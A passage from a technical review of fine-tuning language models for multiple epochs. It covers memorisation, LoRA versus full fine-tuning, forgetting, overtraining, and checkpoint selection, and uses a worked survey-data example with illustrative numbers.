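| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 48.09 | 31.04 | 9.19 | 4.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all weights | 48.62 | 30.77 | 10.46 | 5.27 |

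The epoch-3 Llama model solved more GSM8K problems than the epoch-10 model when each had three or more attempts. Raising the epoch-10 model's temperature did not close the gap when another model picked the best of its answers. The epoch-10 model was also more overconfident and easier to attack. The AUC of one membership inference test rose from 0.585 at epoch 3 to 0.722 at epoch 10.

More epochs did help on some other tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on code, its accuracy on 164 programming problems rose from 47.0% at epoch 2 to 50.6% at epoch 10, although perplexity more than doubled. On open-ended requests, its win rate against a reference model rose from 7.6% at epoch 2 to 10.3% at epoch 3 and above 11% at epoch 6. Its GPQA accuracy rose from 5.4% before fine-tuning to 25.0% after ten epochs, but guessing would also give 25%, so the model may simply have learned to answer in the expected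 form.

### Remedies for over-memorisation

As the simplest remedy, Ruan and colleagues suggest training for one to four epochs. They also advise choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is still acceptable. In their LoRA runs, the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity came from epoch 2, and the one with the highest validation accuracy came from epoch 9. The later checkpoint was 1.3 points better on tests similar to the training data but 2.7 points worse on the others.

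Another remedy is to average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint, which needs no further training. Averaging the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 produced a model that scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six other benchmarks, better than either checkpoint alone.

The researchers also tried giving less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well:

$$L_{\text{MAR}} = -\sum_{t}\big(1-p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\,\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

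Here p_θ, or p for short, is again the model's probability for the correct token. If we treat the weight in brackets as a constant when computing the gradient, the upward push on the correct token's logit falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)². When p = 0.99, the push is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so training almost stops reinforcing tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability.

With this loss, perplexity at epoch 10 was less than half of its usual value, and the average on the other benchmarks was 60.9% instead of 58.1%. Success over several attempts improved between epochs 3 and 10 instead of getting worse. Averaging the two checkpoints trained with this loss raised the score on the other benchmarks to 62.5%, the highest of any method.

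### Why the studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they held different things fixed. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of updates and compared repeating old examples with training on new ones, while Ruan and colleagues fixed the dataset and kept training. Counting repeats, Ruan and colleagues' model had processed 300,000 examples by epoch 3, about six times as many as any run in the other study. Its accuracy had already levelled off, as Olmo3-7B's did between 16 and 128 epochs. Repetition may therefore beat new data early in training, with further passes mostly reducing variety once accuracy has stopped rising.

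The length of the solutions is probably just as important. A model that learns short solutions has little trouble finishing them, so it cannot gain much from the effect that explains the GPQA results. The survey generator also writes short outputs, and they need to be varied, so the fact that repetition helps long reasoning is a poor reason to train it for 32 epochs.

Ruan and colleagues also used a higher learning rate, 2e-4 for their main comparison, while the studies that favour repetition used between 2e-5 and 5e-5. These rates are not directly comparable, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than training all the weights. But the rate also mattered within each study. With LoRA at 2e-5, Llama-3.1-8B took about 20 epochs to reach a similar perplexity. When Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, scores held steady or improved if the rate started at 5e-5 and gradually fell. At a constant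 1e-4, scores on most tests, including mathematics, eventually dropped.

All three studies started from base models, so prior instruction training does not explain the difference between them. It does matter when comparing them with research on forgetting, because an instruction-tuned model already follows requests and refuses harmful ones, and so has more learned behaviour that long fine-tuning could erode.

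Some results remain hard to reconcile. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 epochs. Scores on problems like those in the training data levelled off at about eight epochs, but scores on other kinds of problem peaked at two to four epochs and then declined. Yu and colleagues note that the dip and recovery similarly conflicts with another study, in which performance outside the training domain rose and then fell. They suggest that different test tasks may explain the conflict. The small size of *EvoLM*'s model is another possible reason, since the smallest Qwen3 model gained little from long training.

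### When reinforcement learning follows

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each problem and a program rewards the correct ones. This works only if at least one answer is correct. With eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If extra epochs have cut its success rate on that problem to 0.1%, the chance is less than 1%.

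*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 2 and 32 epochs of fine-tuning on a four-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH500 was almost the same, at 15.2% and 15.8%, but the entropy of the model's predictions fell from 0.184 to 0.024. The 32-epoch model then gained much less from reinforcement learning, and its weights moved less even though its gradients were larger. Moving its weights partway back towards the base model and resetting the most overconfident neurons restored some of its ability to improve.

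A high score after fine-tuning can therefore mislead a developer. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that training for eight epochs instead of two gave better scores before reinforcement learning but worse scores after it. Some repetition still helped. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. They also found that loss on held-out solutions helped predict the final result. This loss was a poor guide to accuracy in the repetition experiments, perhaps because it reflects how much probability a model still gives to other ways of solving a problem.

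Too little fine-tuning can also hurt. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. Results improved sharply once the fine-tuning loss had fallen to about 0.16 and were best at about 0.05, so the model needed to fit its fine-tuning examples closely before reinforcement learning worked well.

The type of data can matter more than repetition. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general chat data before training it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Fine-tuning for more than 20 updates substantially reduced the gains from reinforcement learning. One epoch was nearly 800 updates, so the harm began long before the model saw any example twice.

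## What makes the shift faster or slower?

The effect of five epochs can range from barely changing a model to transforming it. Dataset size, batch size and learning rate set the number and size of the updates, which mostly determine how quickly a model moves from its pretrained behaviour towards fitting the fine-tuning data. Other factors change how much pretrained knowledge the model has lost by the time it reaches a given fit. These include a learning rate that is too high, the length and schedule of pretraining, and the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data.

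### From epochs to updates

The number of updates in a training run is

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{examples}\times\text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

With a batch size of 10, five epochs over 1,000 examples give 500 updates, and five epochs over 10,000 examples give 5,000. Adam, the most common training algorithm, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every update. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives an approximate limit on how far a weight can move. It usually moves less, because successive steps partly cancel out. At a constant learning rate of 1e-5, the limits are:

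| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Exposures per example | Limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.05 |

The first three runs all last five epochs, but the limit varies a hundredfold. The last two runs have the same number of updates, but the larger sample represents the population better. Dataset size therefore affects the trade-off as well as the speed of the shift.

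The learning-rate schedule also affects the speed of the shift. Many runs lower the rate steadily to zero, which halves the limit. With this schedule, the checkpoint after epoch 3 of a ten-epoch run differs from the result of a three-epoch run. If both runs start at the same rate and decay linearly, the learning rate summed over the first three epochs is 70% higher in the ten-epoch run.

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned 6-million-parameter English models until they reached a fixed loss on Spanish. At first, lowering the rate reduced forgetting at that loss. Rofin and colleagues found the same in larger models compared at equal training loss. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of updates needed without changing how much the models forgot.

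A developer who lowers the learning rate without adding updates may undertrain the model. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that a fixed small rate severely hurt performance on the new task.

### How LoRA limits an update

LoRA restricts the form of the change to each weight matrix. It leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B:

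$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The developer chooses a small rank r, and α scales the product BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. BA is the same size as W, but its output depends on only 16 independent directions in the input.

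LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to them. This limits the kind of change but not its size, because a high learning rate can still make BA large. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged, and updates to A have almost no effect until B has grown. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about 100 updates. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, LoRA therefore usually changes the model less than full fine-tuning does.

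### Does LoRA forget less?

The case that it does comes largely from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 110,000 programming examples or 395,000 mathematics examples, with separate runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs. These are some of the scores on programming problems (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K), with the epoch in brackets:

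| Method | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8% (4) | – |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7% (4) | 62.4% (4) |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% (4) | 63.4% (8) |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.7% (8) | 64.2% (4) |

High-rank LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning, but in mathematics it took longer. Full fine-tuning had already reached 64.1% after two epochs.

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on code, the average score was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA. After 16 epochs of training on mathematics, the gap was much smaller, with 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for rank-256 LoRA.

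When models were trained on code, rank-256 LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at the same score on the new task, but for mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Those comparisons used a single learning rate for each method, the one that gave the best score on the new task. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared checkpoints across a range of learning rates, using GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off on Llama 2. They reproduced the 2024 result when they kept only the learning rate that scored best on the new task for each method. At a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less.

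Models forgot less when they were fine-tuned with the same training algorithm used in pretraining. This held for GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and for models pretrained with Muon, a newer algorithm. The choice of algorithm therefore changes the trade-off as well as the speed of the shift.

Other results on LoRA conflict. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both classified text equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. They attribute the forgetting to "intruder dimensions". A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and these are strong new directions, unlike any in the pretrained matrix, that LoRA often adds. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its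 size reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%.

Results also conflict when a model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, and LoRA forgot the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting in BERT of 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so its models had less to forget.

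Two further comparisons found little or no protection from LoRA. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 1.5B learned 193 new answers to medical questions and forgot 286 with LoRA, while it learned 191 and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in a 205-million-parameter model. Their learning rate of 1e-5 for every method was probably too low for LoRA to learn well, but that would not explain the extra forgetting.

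*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested six methods that train few parameters, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. However, much of LoRA's apparent advantage over full fine-tuning comes from shifting the model more slowly at the chosen settings.

### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines found that LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning if it is applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers that hold most of the weights, and has enough parameters to store the information in the dataset. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA matched it at first but fell behind once it ran out of capacity.

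Large batches were an exception, because LoRA's performance on 10,000 reasoning examples fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. The main runs lasted one epoch, with loss measured on the new data, so they show when LoRA learns as fast as full fine-tuning but not whether it forgets as much.

### Memorisation under LoRA

Limited capacity is unlikely to stop LoRA from memorising a small dataset. Thinking Machines estimates that typical text contains around 1 bit of information per token, so 5,000 survey records of 100 tokens each hold about 500,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank of 1, has 3 million parameters and could hold about 6 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter.

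Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying under LoRA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers for ten epochs, then generated 1,000 texts from each and ran a plagiarism detector on them. In one test, they repeated every training sample 20 times in the dataset, so the model saw each one 200 times. The detector flagged more than half of the smallest model's outputs as paraphrases of training text after full fine-tuning, but close to zero after LoRA. Larger models copied more under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA.

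Wang and Li's comparison probably overstates how well LoRA protects against memorisation. They give one learning rate, 2e-4, for all methods. Since LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, its models had probably changed less from the pretrained model after the same ten epochs, and they scored somewhat lower on the task. The attack was also weak, because it started from an empty prompt instead of the opening words of a training text. Ruan and colleagues' ten-epoch run showed that LoRA models can memorise.

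An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022), compared three methods at more similar levels of fit. The methods were full fine-tuning, training only the model's head (the final layer, which produces the logits), and training adapters (small layers inserted into a frozen model). Head-only training was the most vulnerable to attack. According to Wang and Li's account, this held at equal perplexity, and full fine-tuning and adapters leaked about as much as each other.

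Wang and Li found almost no copying with head-only training, the opposite of the 2022 study's result. However, their version also trained the last two transformer layers, and they looked for copied text, while the 2022 study used membership tests and planted secrets. Training fewer weights therefore does not guarantee less memorisation at the same level of fit.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

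The trade-off also depends on how much pretraining the model has had. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. They used the same instruction data for every checkpoint and chose the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the one with 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion checkpoint on following instructions and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its results matched those of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

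Researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When the learning rate was tuned for each task, longer pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on general text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and perplexity on the new task for two.

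Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. If σ_n is the strength of the nth feature, d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise, learning that feature changes the expected loss after noise by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning a new feature of strength σ_n lowers the loss by σ_n², but the noise then damages that feature too, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ_n. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3 overall, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining, only weak features remain to be learned, so further training makes the model with noise added worse. For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues prove that a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays the point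 at which more pretraining does harm, but makes the model fit the new task less well.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives some independent support, finding that longer pretraining can make BERT and OLMo models less stable during fine-tuning. The main challenge comes from Rofin and colleagues, who attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate late in pretraining rather than to the number of tokens alone. They too measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

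Later OLMo-1B checkpoints had both more pretraining and lower learning rates, so comparing checkpoints cannot show which of the two increased the damage. In the small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and longer pretraining still increased the damage. But a longer run with that schedule also makes more updates at low learning rates, so the schedule may still be part of the cause.

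Limited capacity may also contribute, as it did when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a nearly full model on Spanish. But the damage also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtraining harmed OLMo-1B less when the training loss changed gradually from pretraining text to instructions.

### Unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts missing from its pretrained knowledge can make it less accurate on facts it learned in pretraining, mainly in later epochs. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions about people, places and works. They first gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They labelled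 a fact unknown if none of these answers was right, and sorted the known facts into three groups by how reliably the model answered correctly.

They then fine-tuned the model on equally large datasets with different shares of unknown facts. Training stopped either at the best validation score, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, or after 50 epochs, when the model could answer every training question. The table shows accuracy on new questions for datasets made up of a single group:

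| Model's answers before fine-tuning | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

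Fine-tuning for 50 epochs did little harm when the model already knew the training facts reasonably well. But after 50 epochs on facts it didn't know, it got nearly half of the well-known facts wrong.

In mixed datasets, the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early stop, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, removing them helped considerably. A linear formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation:

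$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers accuracy to 36.4%, slightly below its starting value.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested other facts the models had known reliably. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in the training data, it ended at 96%. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly in both cases, so the unknown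 facts made it forget more for the same degree of memorisation. LoRA did not solve the problem at any rank they tried.

To find out why learning new facts can damage existing knowledge, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about two kinds of name. Learning the countries of made-up cities with plausible names, such as "Bergadena", caused errors about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew with the number of facts. When the names were random strings, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. Both kinds of name should have caused errors if the model had run out of space or learned to guess, so the result suggests interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways.

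Another account also involves interference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This effect resembles the shared shift Palit and colleagues found.

The shift also depends on which weights are trained. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training everything. Wang and Li's LoRA also changed only the attention layers, which may partly explain their low copying rates. But the LoRA in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* was limited to those layers too, and the model learned and forgot roughly as much as with full fine-tuning.

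The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only incidentally. After fine-tuning on 15,000 such examples, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below its starting value.

In the survey agency's data, each respondent's combination of answers is a fact unfamiliar to the model, though it is made of the same ordinary words as everyone else's. If survey records behave like these questions, the later epochs, when the model learns individual respondents, are also the most likely to distort what it already knew about similar people.

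## How should the number of epochs be chosen?

Developers can choose the number of epochs by saving several checkpoints and testing each on the tasks the finished model has to do. They need more than one score for this. Validation loss is often lowest after one or two epochs, even when the model's answers stay good or improve with further training. Neither loss nor answer quality shows whether the model is copying its training data or has become worse at other tasks.

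### What changed between one and eight epochs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured several of these scores on the same models. Their four datasets, called support, leasing, security and docs, came from customers of Baseten, the AI company where they work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and also Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,000 examples per task. Runs lasted one, two, four or eight epochs, and each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule.

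Validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch for every 8-billion-parameter model, method and task. By the eighth, it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, and the smallest model overfitted even more. The task score, from an evaluation built with each customer, did not get worse in the same way. The paper inconsistently reports in one passage that this score held steady or rose through eight epochs, and in another that it did not improve after about two.

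The task score may also overstate the benefit of long training. A model created the training data by revising each output until it passed the customer's evaluation, so a fine-tuned model can score well by closely imitating those outputs. O'Neill and colleagues therefore added IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions such as a word limit.

IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on the support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Almost nine tenths of that fall came after the second epoch, but this case is not typical, because O'Neill and colleagues report that most of the overall loss came from fine-tuning itself rather than from additional epochs. LoRA did not protect against the loss. Models trained for eight epochs on one task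 also did worse than the untuned model on the other three tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44 on average.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the loss of general abilities should limit the number of epochs, and they recommend about two. This is good advice if users may later give the model new instructions. The IFEval score matters much less for a model that will only do one fixed task.

The learning-rate schedule may account for some of the damage. In one eight-epoch run on the support task, a constant learning rate gave almost the same validation loss as a falling one (0.13 against 0.14) but a much lower IFEval score (0.15 against 0.39).

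### New examples or more passes

In a follow-up, O'Neill and colleagues trained the two larger models with LoRA on 10,000 and 15,000 examples of three of the tasks. At equal numbers of updates, training on 10,000 examples gave a lower validation loss than repeated passes over 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. But no runs at those two sizes had the same number of updates, so longer training may explain part of this further drop.

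More data did not make longer training worthwhile by this measure. On the larger datasets, four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs for every model and task. IFEval scores also fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.15 on average, although each score came from only 50 prompts.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition helped, but they judged models by final answers, and validation loss rose in their experiments too, so their results conflict with this less than they seem to.

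To estimate the benefit of more data, OpenAI suggests fine-tuning one model on the full dataset and another on half of it. The difference in quality between them is a rough guide to the gain from doubling the data.

### When validation loss is a good guide

Validation loss works better for choosing a learning rate or batch size than for choosing the number of epochs. Across about 220 one-epoch runs, O'Neill and colleagues found that models with lower loss usually had better task scores, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 within each combination of model and method. This is probably because differences in loss after one epoch mostly reflect how much a model has learned, rather than the growing confidence that raises loss later.

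Validation loss can also identify a good epoch when variety matters. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of models that write programs, validation loss on one benchmark was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. On all three benchmarks, the epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best for pass@100. Both measures get worse when a model stops producing some valid solutions.

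For tasks with one attempt per question, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss tends to come too early in training. *AdaTutor* (2026) describes a model that tutors students in mathematics. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, at step 120, reached 88.55% accuracy in simulated lessons, while the one with the best lesson results, at step 220, reached 91.92%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the later checkpoint was chosen and scored on the same lessons.

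In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) avoided this problem by choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and testing them on another. They studied 75 training runs, mostly in mathematics. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last checkpoint.

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on about 300 questions did better than choosing by loss, but not detectably better than keeping the last checkpoint. Across 60 mathematics runs, the average difference between choosing by accuracy and keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35). The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, so a few hundred questions were too few to reliably identify the best one. The runs lasted at most 756 updates, and the last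 checkpoint will be a poor choice after far too much training.

A checkpoint can also match its training data better while performing its task worse. The model in *Paritok-4B* (2026) shortens the text that a coding agent has to read. Its last checkpoint produced the text most similar to the output of the larger model it learned from, but removed too little. The checkpoint from step 2,200 had slightly better overall scores than the one from step 2,000, but the developers released the earlier one because only it passed all four tests on real workloads.

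### Confidence scores can change between epochs

Some applications use a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how fine-tuning affects 12 measures of confidence, such as the average log-probability of the output tokens. The experiments covered six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and school mathematics), making 216 combinations of measure, model and task.

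A useful confidence score is lower for worse outputs. To measure this, the researchers discarded outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracked the average quality of the rest. The area A under the resulting curve gives the prediction-rejection ratio:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The ideal order discards the worst outputs first. If the area is 0.75 for confidence, 0.60 for a random order and 0.90 for the ideal order, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that confidence ranks the outputs perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

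Over ten epochs of fine-tuning, the largest drop in this ratio between consecutive epochs was 0.290, out of almost 2,000 epoch-to-epoch changes. The best way to measure confidence also changed during training. When Qwen2.5 14B translated English into Afrikaans, comparing the probabilities of its candidate translations worked well in the first epochs, but adding them up worked better later.

Fine-tuning made the ratio worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and about 90 of these changes were statistically significant. Between the first and last epochs, the ratio got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were significant. The clearest changes therefore came from the start of fine-tuning rather than from extra epochs.

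Further training often raises a model's confidence without improving its answers. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about short passages, an average of 53% of its answers rose in confidence from one epoch to the next, but only 8% rose in both confidence and quality. A developer who sends low-confidence answers to a person should therefore reset the confidence threshold after choosing a checkpoint.

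### Published recipes and providers' advice

Published recipes use very different numbers of epochs, partly because their developers chose checkpoints in different ways. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an open language model, gives three epochs for instruction tuning. *When History Lies* (2026), which trains models to use tools despite misleading conversation histories, also uses three. The table compares them with three recipes described earlier:

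| Recipe | Epochs trained | How the developers chose |
|---|---|---|
| *OLMo* | 3 | Small pilot experiments |
| *When History Lies* | 3 | Best validation score among saved checkpoints |
| *Don't Repeat Yourself* | 5 | Lowest validation loss, at epoch 1 or 2 |
| LIMA | 15 | By hand, between epochs 5 and 10 |
| InstructGPT | 16 | Reward-model score |

The recipe that used validation loss kept the earliest checkpoints, and the two that used judgements of the answers trained longest. The five recipes used different models and datasets, so we cannot conclude that the choice of score caused this pattern, but the pattern is consistent with the experiments above.

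OpenAI still advises training for one or two fewer epochs when the model's output lacks diversity, and Cohere gives the same advice. For a first run, OpenAI recommends its default settings, which depend on the size of the dataset.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can create no new jobs from 6 January 2027. The service saves a checkpoint after every epoch but keeps only the last three, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. A ten-epoch job keeps only the checkpoints from epochs 8, 9 and 10, so a customer who wants to test epoch 2 has to run a shorter job.

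### A procedure for choosing

*Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes early stopping, which ends training when a validation score meets some condition, from post-hoc selection, which trains for a fixed number of epochs and then picks from the saved checkpoints. Post-hoc selection takes more compute, but it is safer when scores can dip and recover, as they did when Ren and colleagues trained models on long reasoning. A practical procedure is:

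1. Before training, set aside one set of examples for choosing a checkpoint and another for a final test. Decide on any limits that the model must meet, such as a maximum rate of copying.
2. Train for longer than seems necessary and save a checkpoint after every epoch. A high n-gram overlap with the training set, or training-token accuracy near 100%, can show when to stop adding epochs.
3. Score every checkpoint on task quality, copying, general ability and coverage of rare cases, with the same prompts and sampling settings each time.
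4. Reject the checkpoints that break a limit, then choose from the others by the score that matters most for the application.
5. Run the final test on the chosen checkpoint itself, not on a new, shorter run, which would have a different learning-rate schedule.

For the survey generator, coverage is the share of held-out rare records that appear when the model generates M records. If the model always writes the attributes in the same order, the agency can calculate the expected coverage without generating anything:

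$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big[1-(1-q_r)^M\Big]$$

Here R is the number of held-out rare records and q_r is the probability the model gives to record r. This is the pass@N formula with people in place of problems. M should be the number of records the agency will use.

### One set of scores, three choices

Suppose a large survey includes 6,000 respondents whose combination of answers nobody else shares. The agency randomly puts 2,000 of them in the training set, 2,000 in the set for choosing a checkpoint and 2,000 in the final test set. It then trains for 20 epochs and has each of four checkpoints generate a million records. All the numbers in this table are invented:

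| Score | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss per record | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Generated records that a reviewer judges possible | 74% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Missing answers predicted correctly | 61% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Rare training records reproduced | 47% | 55% | 70% | 94% |
| Rare held-out records reproduced | 46% | 43% | 30% | 12% |
| Copying (difference between the two rows above) | 1 point | 12 points | 40 points | 82 points |
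| General instructions followed | 75% | 71% | 58% | 37% |

The rare respondents in the training set were chosen at random, so a model that had learned nothing from individual records would reproduce them at about the same rate as the rare respondents left out. The difference between the two rates therefore measures copying.

The right checkpoint depends on what the agency wants to do:

- **Publishing the records under a privacy limit.** The agency allows at most 5 points of copying, so only epoch 1 qualifies. The margin of error is about 3 points, which leaves the result below the limit. The agency has to accept or filter out many impossible records, and it should also run a membership attack before publication, since low copying does not prove that respondents are safe.
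- **Running a traffic simulation internally.** The agency will not release the records, but needs at least 85% of them to be possible and as many rare types of traveller as it can get. Epoch 3 is best.
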